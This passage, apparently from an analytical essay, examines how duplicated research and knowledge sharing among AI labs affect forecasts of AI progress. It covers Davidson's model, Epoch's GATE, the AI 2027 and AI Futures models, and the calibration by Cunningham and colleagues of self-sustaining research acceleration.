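A merger would have the opposite effect. If the five labs pooled everything and stopped repeating each other's work, the effective input would rise from 2.84 million to 6.13 million without any new chips. Discovery would initially be 36% faster at a λ of 0.4 and 85% faster at 0.8. The gain at 0.4 is smaller than the 65% in the earlier comparison with an isolated OpenAI because here OpenAI already benefits from a quarter of its rivals' work.

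The leader can also gain a larger share without a merger. In AI 2027's compute forecast, the leading company's share of the world's AI compute grows 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute grows 3.4-fold while the world's grows 2.25-fold. If the five labs' total grew 2.25-fold and OpenAI's compute grew 3.4-fold, OpenAI's effective input would grow about 2.8-fold in the first year with s at 0.25. In this case, the choice of measure changes the predicted growth rate, and a forecaster who used the total would expect too little progress.

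### One lab with better AI researchers

The discount could matter most if one lab built AI systems much better at research and kept them for its own use. Suppose such systems tripled the useful research OpenAI got from its compute, while its rivals had nothing similar. The predicted effect would then depend heavily on whose work the forecaster counted.

| What the forecaster counts | Increase in research input | Increase in the rate of discovery if λ is 0.6 |
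|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 3.0 times | 93% |
| OpenAI and a quarter of its rivals' work | 2.2 times | 62% |
| All five labs in full | 1.6 times | 31% |

A forecaster who counted only OpenAI would overestimate the acceleration, because part of OpenAI's past progress came from rivals who had not become faster. Counting every lab in full would lead to an underestimate. If OpenAI's own research became ten times as productive, it would make up 94% of the effective input, and the forecaster could then reasonably ignore the rivals.

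These differences disappear if rivals build equally good systems, since every lab's input then triples. Rivals have often matched a published result within months, so one lab's advantage might not last long. A lab that never released its research systems would be harder to match, because rivals couldn't test them or train on their answers.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. But that share was presumably very small to begin with, and more use of AI in research doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries.

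AI systems that do research could also increase duplication. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If several labs gave similar agents the same problem, the agents would probably find many of the same easy improvements, and s would fall.

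### What forecasting models count

None of the main forecasting models discussed here has a separate term for what one lab learns from another. Some treat all AI research as one shared effort, and others represent a single company.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model is an influential early example of the shared approach. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the group behind AI 2027, explains how the model works. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to automate them. The share of tasks AI could do and the compute for experiments and for running AI workers determined the research input. A version of the Jones equation turned that input into software efficiency, which raised effective compute and let AI automate more tasks. Because the model included research on chips, which labs mostly buy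 from other companies, it was closer to a count of the industry than of one lab. It used a single level of software efficiency for everyone, which in effect set s to 1.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to the post, newer data on compute and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This large change suggests that input growth affected the forecast much more than a discount that shifts the date by several months would have.

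Epoch AI's model of the wider economy, *GATE* (2025), also has one shared stock. Investment in AI adds to the stock of effective compute, which determines how much work AI can automate, and automation then affects how much the economy can invest. The model solves for the plan that a benevolent planner would choose for the whole economy, and such a planner would have no reason to pay for the same experiment in five companies. *GATE* therefore also corresponds to an s of 1. It leaves out both duplication, which makes research less efficient, and the extra spending that rivalry causes, so the two omissions affect its results in opposite directions.

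The forecasts by the AI 2027 group count only the leader. Their December 2025 model projects the compute and staff of the leading AI project. Research effort is the rate at which the project can run experiments multiplied by its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Software efficiency, S, then improves according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The default assumption is that doubling the number of coders raises their combined output by only 41%. This penalty applies to people working in parallel inside one project, so it doesn't account for duplication between companies. A 2026 update by the AI Futures Project still defines a main milestone as the point when the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

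The leading project's growth rate noticeably affects these forecasts. The December 2025 model predicted superhuman coding AI about five years later than the AI 2027 version had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of that difference to slower projected growth in the leading project's compute and staff. It attributes another year to adding experiment compute as an input, since the older model had counted only labour.

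Another one-lab model appears in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Their measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. They write it as

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F can be almost any smooth function. Experiment compute drives the growth of A. OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, and in the model the growth of one is proportional to the growth of the other.

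OpenAI also learned from other labs during those years, starting with the transformer. That doesn't undermine the prediction if a chip shortage slows every lab equally, but the prediction would be too pessimistic if only OpenAI slowed down. Suppose OpenAI's compute grew only twofold in a year while its rivals' still grew fourfold. With s at 0.25, OpenAI's effective input would grow about 2.8-fold, because it could still use some of its rivals' findings.

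All these one-lab models can implicitly include what the leader has learned from rivals. If a modeller fits the equations to the leader's record, some of the progress that appears to come from the leader's compute came from other labs. The forecast is still sound if the leader and its rivals grow together, but it will exaggerate the effect of any speed-up or slowdown by the leader alone.

### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

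Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff. In their model, better AI increases research effort, more effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and higher efficiency produces better AI. The process sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

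In their calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research, which is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, is 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. A threefold improvement in efficiency therefore adds about seven points.

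The remaining quantity is how much research effort increases when AI models improve by one point on the index. With a return of 1, a 15% increase in effort eventually raises efficiency by about 15%, which adds roughly one point. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore about 15% more research effort per point (1/6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic sold in February 2025, when measured gains from AI were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

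The calibration mixes industry and company data. The threefold growth in effort comes from the world's supply of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold a year, and from staff numbers at frontier labs, which grew two- to threefold. Using the leader's own growth would raise the threshold slightly. If compute made up two-thirds of research spending and grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, effort would grow 3.6-fold and the threshold would be 18%.

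The model has no term for rivals or sharing. A constant level of duplication wouldn't affect the return, which depends only on growth rates, but a change in sharing would. For instance, if s had fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 over two years, effective research effort would have grown about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Since efficiency still tripled, each unit of effort must have achieved more than it seemed to, and the threshold would drop to 13%.

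Sharing matters more if only one company's research accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Anthropic adopting a model that scores one point higher. With its December 2025 compute and s at 0.25, Anthropic's own research made up only 49% of its effective input. If no other lab had an equally good model, Anthropic would need to raise its own research productivity by 31% per point, about twice the 15% in the paper. The 15% threshold would still apply if rivals improved at the same time.

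The growth of algorithmic efficiency is a much larger source of uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates including threefold annual growth for early training, and 3.5-fold and tenfold annual growth for all methods combined. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort tripled, the threshold would be about 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey.

Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. AI progress accelerated on its own in 49% of the simulations. Knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether this happens, while knowing the growth of research input would remove 11%. By these estimates, a forecaster would learn more from measuring efficiency better than from knowing exactly how much work the labs duplicate.
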